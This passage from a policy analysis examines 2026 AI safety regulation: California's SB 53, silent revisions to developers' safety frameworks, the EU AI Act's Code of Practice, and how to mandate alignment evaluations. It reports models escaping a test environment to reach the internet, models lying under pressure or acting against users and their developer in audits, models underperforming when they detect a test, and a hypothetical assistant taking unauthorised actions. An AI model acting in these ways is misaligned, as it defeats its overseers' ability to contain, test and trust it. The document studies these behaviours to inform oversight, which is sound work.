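In September 2026, the Midas Project alleged more broadly that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI assigned no risk tiers in its system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, all released after it published the new framework. The cards had no sections for the new framework's four categories. They instead reported evaluations under the Preparedness Framework, which, according to the Midas Project,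 includes no assessment of loss of control.

OpenAI replied that it was confident in its compliance. It said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach and that the newer document explained how its practices matched particular legal requirements.

The framework's text gives each side some support. OpenAI promises to use the tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", and never plainly promises to publish a tier for each model. But it also states, without qualification, that models will undergo evaluations before deployment to see whether they may have reached a new tier, and that it reviews the tiers for each category when deciding whether to accept a risk. SB 53 requires the company to publish summaries of its assessments under the framework and their results. If OpenAI assessed loss of control for GPT-6 Astra, readers should have been able to find a summary.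 If it did not, it may have failed to follow its framework. Its best defence is probably that the Preparedness evaluations were the assessments, which would be easier to accept if they covered loss of control.

A court could decide this only if the Attorney General brought a case, and he has apparently taken no public action on either complaint. He has acted against OpenAI over other matters. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena in September in an investigation into incidents involving OpenAI's models. The state sued in November. The California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Scripps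 News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) also mentions allegedly deceptive safety claims. Neither summary of the suit mentions missing risk tiers.

The incident that attracted the most attention was one OpenAI disclosed in July, in which its models broke out of a contained testing environment and exploited security weaknesses to reach the internet. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not cover the incident and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, considers this a mistake. Legislators had narrowed several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. If a model escapes without hurting anyone or causing enormous damage, the developer has to report it only if the model deceived the developer in the way the law describes.

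### System cards before and after January 2026

If SB 53 led developers to measure new things, some kinds of test should appear in system cards for the first time after the law took effect. The table compares what three developers did before and after that date.

| Developer | Before 2026 | During 2026 | Explanations other than SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Evaluations under the Preparedness Framework | The same framework, with a first "high" rating for cybersecurity and proxy tests of long-range autonomy | More capable models; the autonomy tests may be older |
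| Anthropic | System cards covering capabilities, safety evaluations and risk assessments | A promise of risk reports every three to six months | The promise is in the voluntary policy |
| xAI | A test of how often models lie, with a maximum rate for release | A framework with no numerical limit on lying | European rules; xAI may still run the test |

None of these changes is clearly a new type of evaluation that SB 53 caused. The proxy tests of autonomy come closest, because OpenAI relied on them to argue that it had followed its framework. But OpenAI's own rules already gave it a reason to run them, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model whose cybersecurity rating made the question urgent. The table is also based on accounts of the documents rather than a full inventory of the tests in each card, so it could miss a small addition.

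The absence of loss-of-control tiers from OpenAI's later cards is more informative. After a new legal document described this kind of assessment, OpenAI released three models whose cards did not report one. OpenAI may have done the assessment privately, but the law had not yet led it to publish the result.

Google's conduct in February also shows how much discretion developers have. It released an update to Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model, that scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. Gallagher reports that Google first pointed to its evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro, then said additional safety evaluations had confirmed the model was safe. Those evaluations may well have been new measurements, but Google apparently hadn't published them when it released the update.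 SB 53 requires a new transparency report when a model is substantially modified, but lets each developer explain in its framework how it decides which modifications are substantial.

Deception tests can't show that the law changed what developers measure, because some developers were already publishing them in 2025, as Mamirov and colleagues found. xAI's August 2025 framework barred the release of models that lied at least half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, the company released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, on the grounds that the limit didn't apply to coding models.

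xAI kept the limit in its framework of 30 December 2025, two days before SB 53 made such promises binding, and removed it in June 2026. The new version states that xAI applies acceptance criteria to each risk but gives no maximum rate of lying. This is what one would expect if a binding framework makes companies promise less. However, the new wording about "systemic risk" is close to the language of the EU's rules, so xAI may have been rewriting the document for a different regulator.

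The date a company added a test cannot by itself show whether the law prompted it, because companies knew in September 2025 that the law was coming and could have added tests before it took effect in January. A comparison group would be hard to find, because few companies with revenue below $500 million can afford to train a model with 10²⁶ operations. SB 53 requires developers to keep for five years any material they redact from published documents, but it does not require them to keep a dated log of their tests.

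### Changes to frameworks that developers did not announce

A duty to follow a framework constrains a developer less if the developer can change the framework without readers noticing. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every available public version of 12 developers' safety frameworks. Zhu then traced 710 commitments across 12 revisions and checked whether the developer's account of each revision, such as a changelog or an announcement, mentioned the changes. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered, for example, who had to act, how strong the obligation was or what triggered it.

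Eight of the revisions came with some account of the changes, and those eight contained 392 material changes. The accounts failed to identify 252 of these (64%) by a strict standard, and 118 (30%) by a lenient one that accepts a vague reference to the type of commitment. One Google threshold illustrates the difference between the standards. It originally applied to an AI system that substantially accelerated AI development, "e.g. 2x", compared with the rate from 2020 to 2024. The new version gives no number and refers only to "historical rates", while Google's announcement described its thresholds as "sharpened". A reader of the announcement would know that Google had changed its thresholds but not that this one had become vaguer.

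Excluding new commitments, 230 of 306 material changes (75%) weakened or removed a commitment or moved it to another document. By the strict standard, developers' accounts missed 70% of the weakened commitments, 52% of the strengthened ones, and 72% of changes to how developers would carry out evaluations. Outsiders who rely on changelogs may therefore not learn that a company has promised a less demanding test.

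SB 53's requirement to justify revisions does not seem to have helped. The strict rate was 60% for three revisions before January 2026 and 67% for five afterwards. Zhu recognises that this is a weak test of the law. The later revisions include one to Anthropic's voluntary policy, which is not its legal framework, and one by the South Korean company Naver. Without those two, the later rate is 66%, so they do not explain the lack of improvement, but only three later revisions remain.

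xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. The one in June 2026 made 44 material changes, including the removal of the limit on lying. SB 53 requires a published justification for a material modification, so this may be a violation. But the law doesn't define the term, and Zhu's definition applies to individual commitments rather than to the framework as a whole.

Zhu used language models for much of the coding, and no second person checked it independently. Different models agreed well on which changes were material and on their direction, but less well on whether an account had fully announced a change. The finding that most changes weakened commitments is therefore more secure than the exact figure of 64%.

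Zhu proposes that the law require developers to list each material change and its direction. Anthropic comes closest to this by publishing marked-up versions of most revisions to its voluntary policy. Its compliance framework also has a changelog, which records revisions to the risk tiers in March, June and July 2026. But Anthropic has withdrawn the earlier versions, so nobody outside the company can check the changelog against them.

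### Arguments about the law

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, sets out the case for SB 53. It argues that because AI changes so fast, governments that act early may entrench rules that don't work, while those that wait may leave the public exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is supposed to ease this dilemma by generating evidence for later laws. It lets the companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own methods, but requires them to disclose what they find. Some of the report's many writers and advisers have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI or the state office that receives developers' reports.

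The argument for flexibility is strong where nobody yet knows how to measure a risk. If California had written OpenAI's tiers into law, it would have locked in a scheme that OpenAI expects to change. Precise limits can also lead companies to aim just below them. After the coding model, xAI released one that lied 49% of the time, just under its limit of 50%. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

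The claim that the law generates evidence is less convincing, because a company that has run no test has nothing to disclose. The law's "trust but verify" approach is also weaker on verification, since the state receives summaries that the companies write themselves, and legislators removed the audits that would have checked them. The best remaining check may be the law's protection for whistleblowers, because the employees who assess these risks know which tests the company skipped. The Ziosi report accepts that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and calls the law a first step.

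Critics object that companies write their own rules and then judge whether they have followed them. Gallagher compares this unfavourably with financial auditing, where companies do not write the accounting standards they are audited against. She argues that audits would achieve little if companies promised little in their frameworks. She also thinks a maximum penalty of $1 million is too small to deter a company like OpenAI, which was valued at $730 billion.

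Her best evidence comes from Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy. He wrote that its strict commitments created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because finding such capabilities could have forced the company to slow down while its competitors did not. He does not believe this led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. But if a voluntary promise can create that much pressure, a legally binding one could create more. A company can relieve that pressure by weakening the promise, as Anthropic did, or by choosing tests on which its models are less likely to reach the threshold.

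### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, closely follows SB 53, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. Both laws require safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports. Dunne (2026) identifies an oversight office as the RAISE Act's main addition.

Illinois went further in July 2026 with a law that requires an independent third party to audit developers' safety practices. Dunne says no other American jurisdiction requires this. An auditor could find that a company had skipped a test it promised, or had never assigned the risk tiers in its framework. But auditing safety practices is different from testing the model. If the framework promises only that experts will consider a risk, the auditor may need to see only the minutes of their meeting.

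California may make independent verification compulsory. Moses reports that in September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to prepare recommendations on this by 16 November. No current California law sets a standard that a frontier model must meet before release.

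## The EU AI Act's duty to evaluate general-purpose models

California lets developers decide whether to test their models for catastrophic risks, but the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to run such tests. The Act also requires a much wider group of developers to document their models, so the same law contains both a duty to test and a duty only to report.

### Articles 53 and 55

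Article 53(1)(a) requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models in the EU to keep up-to-date technical documentation on each model, covering its training, its testing and "the results of its evaluation" (European Commission, *Article 53*). They must give this documentation to national authorities or the Commission's AI Office on request. Open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk, which roughly means a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models.

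This wording implies that the provider has evaluated its model but does not prescribe any test, so a provider that ran one benchmark can document just that one. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Annex XI*, the minimum contents apply "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model", which gives the provider of a small model a further reason to write little. The most likely new measurement under Article 53 is energy use. Annex XI requires a known or estimated figure, and the Commission can prescribe how providers calculate it. A company that had never calculated this figure would have to, although it could estimate it from its computing records.

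Article 55 applies only to models with systemic risk. The law presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces the main duty, which is to evaluate the model using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model do harm or get around its safeguards. A provider that only wrote "we did not test for this" would not meet either requirement.

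However, most companies that can afford to train such a model were already testing their models in some way. Whether Article 55 adds anything therefore depends on what counts as an adequate evaluation, which the article barely addresses. Until a European standard exists, providers can rely on a code of practice to show that they comply.

### What the Code of Practice requires

The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025. Independent experts wrote it, and its safety chapter covers Article 55. The vice-chairs included Anka Reuel, who led the study of social impact evaluations, and Marta Ziosi, who wrote the Carnegie report on SB 53. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, name four risks that every signatory with a systemic-risk model must assess:

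- cyber offence, or help with large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers
- loss of control

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, such as risks to privacy or public health. For each risk they identify, they must describe how the harm could happen, evaluate the model, estimate how likely and severe the harm would be, and decide whether the risk is acceptable. They must finish this before releasing the model.

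The Code sets standards for evaluations but lets providers choose the tests and sets no pass mark. Results must be reproducible and hold outside the test environment, and each evaluation must include some open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. One way it suggests to make results accurate is to keep test questions out of the training data. No company adequately disclosed this overlap in the 2025 transparency index. Evaluators need enough time, and the Code gives 20 business days as suitable for most methods.

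The most demanding standard concerns elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. Suppose a developer asks its model 200 virology questions. The model answers 90 correctly (45%) with one attempt at each, and 130 (65%) when it can search scientific papers and gets five attempts at each. If the developer's threshold for extra safeguards is 60%, only the second result triggers them. A developer that wanted to avoid the expense of safeguards could report a genuine result from the first method. The Code rules this out by requiring methods at least as good as those a likely attacker would use. It also requires developers to minimise the risk that a model deliberately performs badly because it detects a test.

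These standards could lead to more thorough tests of familiar risks. The Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the standards with what eight developers had reported. The methods it lists include cyber tests with flexible limits on how much text a model can generate, and weapons tests that give a model five attempts. But several of the models came out before the Code, so the comparison cannot show that the Code led anyone to adopt these methods.

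Signatories must also bring in independent outside evaluators unless the model is no riskier than an earlier one, or they searched early, for instance with a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. Signatories that find nobody must allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable.

The Code is less clear about whether developers must run alignment evaluations. It lists misalignment, deception and resistance to having goals changed as possible sources of risk, so a signatory could hardly ignore them. But evaluations must assess a model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects", and the "and/or" may allow a developer to test what a model can do without testing what it tends to do. Risk tiers must also refer to capabilities, but "may" include propensities.

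### The model report and earlier models

By the time a signatory releases a model, it must send the AI Office a model report. The report must include all evaluation results relevant to the risks, how the developer ran and scored each test, and at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each test. The AI Office can ask for more examples, which makes it harder for a developer to present a weak test as a strong one. The report must also explain why the remaining risks are acceptable.

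The AI Office doesn't have to approve the report before the release. If it believes a signatory is acting in good faith, it can let the signatory send a shorter interim report and the full one up to 15 business days later. Unlike the FDA, which must approve a new drug before it is sold, the AI Office would normally have to raise any objection after the model was already on sale.

A signatory doesn't have to repeat the parts of a model's previous assessment that are still appropriate. It can refer to information the AI Office already has and write one report for several related models. It can save the most work by showing that a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier model, which the Code calls a safe reference model.

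Suppose a developer released a large model in June 2025 and wants to release a cheaper one now.

| Benchmark | Earlier model | Cheaper model | Could the cheaper model qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70% | 62% | Yes, for biological risks |
| Cyberattacks | 40% | 55% | No, not for cyber offence |

If the developer also knows of no other relevant difference between the models, it can skip the outside evaluation of biological risks, but it still needs one for cyber offence. If a model qualifies for every risk, the developer also doesn't have to update the model's report every six months.

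Even the exemption requires some measurement, because the developer has to run the light benchmarks to claim it. Its weakness is that a model released before the Code was published can serve as the reference model without having gone through the Code's full assessment, provided the developer has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. A company that tested such a model poorly might have no such grounds. This matters less for the most advanced models, which usually score higher than their predecessors and so don't qualify for the exemption.

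Companies can also reuse *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a ready-made framework for the Code that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, put in the public domain. A small developer could adapt it in much less time than it would need to write its own. However, the model report must contain some test results, which copying the template would not produce.

### Who signed and who refused

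*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Many of the others, such as the Italian telecoms company Fastweb, are probably too small for Article 55 to apply. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list.

Meta refused to sign the EU's AI Code of Practice. Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025) quotes Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, who complained of legal uncertainties and of "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". If he is right about the measures, signatories have agreed to do more than Article 55 requires, and the additional tests would result from the Code rather than the law. Supporters could reply that Article 55 requires state-of-the-art evaluation and that the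 Code only explains what this involves.

Although Meta refused to sign, it is still bound by Article 55 and has to show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. The Commission promises signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that they could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. A company that already ran most of the tests would need little extra work to get these benefits.

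### Harmful manipulation as a test case

Developers had their own reasons to test for cyberattacks and biological weapons, and their safety frameworks covered both before the Code existed. Those frameworks covered manipulation less consistently, so manipulation is a better test of whether naming a risk in the Code leads companies to measure it.

OpenAI used to measure persuasion, a similar risk, under its Preparedness Framework. Its system cards reported, for example, how persuasive people found a model's arguments compared with those users had posted on a Reddit debating forum. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework in April 2025. Three months later, the Code named harmful manipulation as a risk, and OpenAI signed the Code.

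OpenAI lists harmful manipulation in its 2026 Frontier Governance Framework, but calls its approach exploratory and sets no tiers for it. It believes that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand, because many of the risks come from influence operations (coordinated campaigns to shift public opinion). This view is scientifically reasonable. An experiment in which 500 people each talk to a model for ten minutes can show how persuasive the model is, but it reveals little about what someone could do with 10,000 fake accounts, which monitoring could detect.

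This view is harder to reconcile with the Code, which requires signatories to evaluate models before release as well as monitor them afterwards. For manipulation and the other three risks it names, the Code requires measurable tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. Signatories may use other criteria where tiers are unsuitable, but only for risks they identify themselves. OpenAI also writes that it currently estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three risks, which implies that it doesn't yet do so for manipulation. The Code requires an estimate for each risk, although a single word such as "moderate" would be enough.

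The published framework is only a summary of the one OpenAI gives the AI Office, so the full version may contain tiers. OpenAI may also have run tests that it hasn't published. But if it had a working set of manipulation tests, it would have had little reason to say it was in the early stages of developing an approach.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, two months after the Code came out, and set a threshold for dangerous capability. In 2026 its researchers published experiments on whether a model told to manipulate people could change their beliefs and choices. Of the three companies' public tests, these experiments are the most likely to be new measurements that the Code encouraged. But Google DeepMind had already tested its Gemini 1.0 models for persuasion and deception in 2024, so it had the interest and the staff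 to study the subject long before the Code.

Anthropic also studied persuasion early, publishing an experiment in April 2024 that compared how much arguments by its models and by people changed readers' minds. But its December 2025 compliance framework left out manipulation. Anthropic may have added it since, or may cover it in documents that only the AI Office receives.

All three companies had therefore measured persuasion voluntarily before the Code named manipulation, but their public documents diverged afterwards. The Code seems to have led OpenAI to list the risk again, but not to resume testing for it. This fits the economic theory of measurement avoidance, since manipulation tests help little with development and could embarrass a company. They are also slow and expensive because they need human participants, whereas software can mark most answers to a biology quiz.

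### Enforcement since August 2026

Article 55 took effect on 2 August 2025, with enforcement starting a year later, as for the training data summaries. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) advises providers to check which of their models were on the market before 2 August 2025, because providers have longer to bring those models into compliance.

The AI Office used the year to talk to companies. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes "technical compliance dialogues" in which officials discuss how a provider assesses its risks, and calls them the first tool of choice even now. They resemble the FDA's negotiations over paediatric study plans. An official could ask a company in private why it has no manipulation test, and the company might then design one. The law would then have changed what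 the company measures without leaving a public record.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to demand information, test models itself, require safeguards and order a company to withdraw a model. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. A company can be liable just for refusing a request for information. The higher limit applies, so the percentage sets the maximum for any company with turnover above €500 million. For a company with turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53.

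The Commission's power to test models could produce new measurements even if developers made none themselves. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* summarises the detailed rules, in force since 10 August 2026, on how providers must give the Commission access and how the Commission appoints independent experts. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announces a lead scientific adviser to support its testing and a secure channel for whistleblowers.

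The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about Article 55. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, describes the AI Office as very cooperative before August and thinks it now expects companies to have their documents ready.

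*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their recent safety incidents, including how they changed their risk assessments afterwards. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. A company might well need to take measurements before it could answer such a question.

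Critics doubt that the AI Office can do much with the answers. Forty of its 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe (*40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). In November, an open letter from three civil society groups, with several researchers and members of the European Parliament, argued that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. It called for the EU to build the capacity to verify their evaluation results. A team of 40 could check a sample of results, but it would struggle to repeat every evaluation for every new model.

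It is also unclear whether the Act covers tests that go wrong. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises New York Times reporting that enforcement was uncertain when OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment in July, because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. The Code is broader, since its signatories agree to assess risks throughout a model's life, including its development. OpenAI signed the Code, so the AI Office could at least ask whether it had kept that commitment.

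### What outsiders can see

Almost all the evidence about Article 55 is confidential. The AI Office must protect the trade secrets it receives, and signatories have to publish summaries of their model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summaries can leave out commercially sensitive information and need only describe results at a high level. An outsider who finds no manipulation test in a system card can't tell whether the developer ran one and reported the results only to the AI Office.

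The AI Office is better placed to measure the law's effect. Signatories must keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations under the Code for at least ten years after a model's release. If the AI Office collected these and asked for test records from before August 2025, it could count how many kinds of test were new and publish the totals without revealing any company's results. So far it has no practice comparable to the FDA's publication of its drug reviews.

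Wan and colleagues found that signatories scored slightly higher than other companies in the 2025 transparency index, which is the nearest thing to a public comparison so far. Signing may not have caused the difference. Companies that were already open about their models had less to lose by signing, so one would expect signatories to score higher even if the Code changed nothing. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses also scored unusually well, and three of the four in the index (IBM, Writer and Amazon) had signed.

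IBM alone could account for much of the difference. It scored 95, while the average for all 13 companies was about 41. The Commission lists seven of the 13, including IBM, as signatories of the whole Code. If IBM had scored 41, their average would have been nearly 8 points lower.

Comparing each company with its own earlier score reduces this problem, but the changes do not clearly favour signatories either. Mistral signed, yet its score fell more between 2024 and 2025 than Meta's, while AI21 Labs, which did not sign, lost only about 9 points. The 2025 scores also predate the AI Office's enforcement powers, so a later edition might show a larger effect.

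Even a later edition of the index would provide little information about testing, because the index counts what companies make public, while signatories to the Code send their most detailed results to the AI Office. A signatory could run twice as many risk evaluations, report them all to the AI Office and gain no points on the index.

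## What a duty to run alignment evaluations would have to specify

The EU's Code of Practice lists deception as a possible source of risk but doesn't specify a test for it. A legislature that wanted developers to run alignment evaluations would have to write most of the requirement itself. It could start from the tests developers already choose to run.

### What developers already test

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) has a section on loss of control with several alignment evaluations. One is a modified version of MASK, the honesty test for which xAI once set a limit. A tester first gives the model a reason to lie, for example by telling it to promote a faulty product, and records its answer. The tester then asks separately what the model believes. If the model's belief is consistent and its first answer contradicts it, the tester counts a lie.

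xAI also ran an automated audit. Software adapted from Anthropic's tool Petri 2.0 put the model into detailed scenarios and pressed it to misbehave.

| Behaviour | Grok 4 | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Lies under pressure (MASK) | 43% | 27% |
| Changes its answer to match a user's mistake | 7% | 4% |
| Acts against the user | 23% | 14% |
| Acts against xAI | 12% | 4% |
| Helps with misuse when its standing instructions encourage it | 16% | 32% |

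The last result got worse, which xAI attributes to the newer model following such instructions more closely.

Five months earlier, xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) covered only lying and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in its section on worrying tendencies. SB 53 took effect between the two cards, so it may have prompted xAI to add the sabotage scenarios. But Petri 2.0 also came out in 2026, and xAI may simply have started using a new tool.

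The April card omits the number of scenarios the audit used. If it used 100 for each model, the fall from 23% to 14% might well be due to chance, but with 1,000 it almost certainly wouldn't be. xAI also let outsiders audit an early version of Grok 4.20 for deception and scheming (secretly pursuing aims of its own), but the card does not include their findings.

By August xAI was publishing fewer tests. Its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) describes the company's most capable model to date. The card's contents page lists six coding benchmarks but only two tests under "Behaviors", a version of MASK and a test of sycophancy. xAI may have repeated the sabotage audit privately, but no law had required it to run the audit at all.

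### The choices a law would have to make

In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal law under which companies would evaluate their models for misalignment and other severe risks. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) examined the proposal clause by clause and found that it left most of the difficult details for later.

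A duty to run alignment evaluations would have to specify when a developer must test. Testing only at release is too late for a model that the company first uses internally, although a release has the advantage of a clear date. If a developer starts using a model to write its own software in January and releases the model in June, a test at release comes five months after the model could first have done damage. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends checking alignment throughout a model's life. The law also needs to specify which updates require a new test. If developers decide which updates are large enough to count, they can avoid testing some of them, as New York employers could avoid the law on hiring software by giving the software slightly less weight in their decisions.

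A duty to test for "misalignment" would mean little unless the law also defined a failure. In xAI's audit, Grok 4.20 occasionally acted against its operator's interests after it found evidence of extreme harm, such as a plan to flood a village. Some people would call that sabotage, and others would want a model to do it. A legislature could avoid this dispute by requiring tests for narrower behaviour, such as deleting a user's files without permission. It should also ask for separate figures for each party the model acts against, because a single average would have hidden that Grok 4.20 acted against users more often than against xAI.

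The protocol sets details such as the number of questions, the scoring rule and the model's settings, all of which can change the result. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) describes a model that can reason before it answers or skip that step to save time. According to Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, the model's dishonesty rate on MASK was 47% with reasoning and 63% without. A developer free to choose the setting could use the one that gives the better score.

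Developers who write their own protocols, as they write their own frameworks under SB 53, can also pick tests that their models will pass. Khan warns that whoever defines a benchmark defines what counts as dangerous, so a neutral law that relies on the industry's benchmarks would in effect be the industry's own law. Regulators still need the companies' expertise. Khan proposes that a public body publish its methods, have independent experts validate them and keep the final say. The regulator could also agree a protocol with each developer, as the FDA does for paediatric studies.

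The duty would also have to specify who runs the test. The developer can do it most cheaply because it already has the model and the staff, but it also has the most to lose from a bad result. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered more than 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported one, their scores differed by more than a 5% margin about half the time. Different settings probably explain much of this, but a reader who sees only the developer's score can't tell whether anyone else would have got the same one.

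Whoever runs the test should give the regulator a plan beforehand, just as sponsors register clinical trials in advance. Otherwise a developer could try five sets of scenarios and publish only the most flattering results. xAI reports that it revised its audit to make the scenarios more realistic. That is good practice, but readers cannot tell what results it had seen before it made the changes. The plan might have to stay confidential until after the test, because a developer that saw the questions could train its model on them.

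The duty to report should cover every result under the plan, including inconclusive ones and later corrections. xAI disclosed in the Grok 4.1 card that it had mistakenly measured refusals of harmful requests only in English for earlier cards, and it corrected Grok 4.6's MASK result five days after first publishing the card. Some material, such as detailed questions about weapons, is too dangerous to publish. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting reviewers see such material in confidence. If confidential review is impossible, a developer could still mention the result but not use it to justify a release. The proposal was written for papers at an AI conference, but a regulator could apply the same rule.

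The law also has to specify what happens after a bad result. Under OpenAI's proposal, a federal agency would test the most capable models before release and recommend safeguards, but could not block a release. If the agency missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. Khan objects that the rule would constrain developers least when the agency was most overloaded, and suggests briefly extending the deadline instead. Eight days after OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic proposed letting the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

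### One clause in three strengths

Suppose a developer is about to release an assistant that reads and sends its customers' email. The developer has tested the assistant for lying and found that it lied in 30% of cases. It has never tested whether the assistant takes unauthorised actions, such as sending a message without asking, so nobody knows that the assistant does this in 5% of tasks.

| Strength | Wording of the clause | What the developer must do |
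|---|---|---|
| Report | "A developer shall publish the results of any evaluation of whether its model lies or takes unauthorised actions." | Publish the 30% |
| Report or explain | "A developer shall publish these results or, for a behaviour it has not evaluated, its reasons." | Publish the 30% and a sentence on unauthorised actions |
| Run and report | "Before release, a developer shall run the agency's 400-task evaluation of each behaviour and publish the results, whatever they are." | Run both evaluations and publish both results |

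The weakest clause would only require developers to report the results of tests they already run, so it would produce no new measurement. It may even reduce testing. A developer that tests its model for lying might have to publish an embarrassing figure, while a competitor that doesn't run the test would have nothing to report. The developer could save money and trouble by dropping the test the next year.

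A "report or explain" duty still requires only reporting. A developer can comply by truthfully writing that no accepted test of unauthorised actions exists. But customers can read that explanation and ask about it, and the developer's own safety staff can use it to argue for a test. There is some evidence that a duty to explain affects decisions inside a company. Karnofsky (2026) writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that after Anthropic published a report on its safeguards against misuse, when staff considered changing a safeguard, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to justify the change in the next update. Writing the report also showed the company its main weaknesses, though this came from gathering existing information rather than running new tests.

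A developer that wants to publish a result, but not a bad one, could also comply with the middle clause by running a very small test. If the assistant takes an unauthorised action in 5% of tasks, the chance of seeing none in 20 tasks is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, and the developer could then truthfully publish a perfect score.

Under the strongest clause, the developer has to run 400 tasks and should expect about 20 failures. The developer and its customers learn how often the assistant fails on these tasks. But the clause gives the developer no reason to test anything else, such as whether the assistant hides its mistakes. The developer might also train the assistant on the agency's tasks, which would improve the score without necessarily making the assistant safer elsewhere, so the agency would need to keep writing new tasks.

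A legislature could vary the strength of the duty by requiring a specified test for behaviour that researchers know how to measure, and an explanation for the rest.

### The objection that nobody can measure alignment

Khan notes that loss of control has no accepted measure, and argues that a duty to monitor something researchers cannot yet define binds nobody until a measure exists. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that for some properties, more or better testing of the same kind would not help. If a model has a hidden aim but behaves well throughout a test, its record will be identical to that of a model with no such aim. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

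If the email assistant had passed all 400 tasks, its true rate of ordinary failures could still plausibly have been as high as 0.75%, or 7,500 failures a day at a million tasks a day. This calculation assumes that customers' tasks resemble those in the test, but a model with a hidden aim might act on that aim only in some rare situation that the test did not include.

Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests are good evidence for some claims, such as that a model has a dangerous ability or that its bias stays within a certain limit. They object to using such tests to show that deception or hidden aims are absent. A legislature that accepts this distinction could require a developer to measure how often a model lies in 1,000 set situations, but it should not treat a low figure as proof that the model is honest.

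One reply to the objection is that a mandate can pay for better measures and standardise them. OpenAI's proposal would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal agency, develop methods with companies and researchers and give grants to organisations that build tests. A draft bill in the US House implied an agency budget of roughly $100 million a year. A common protocol would also help because published results are hard to reproduce. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of the results they gathered for *Evaluation Cards* lacked at least one basic detail about how the tester ran the model.

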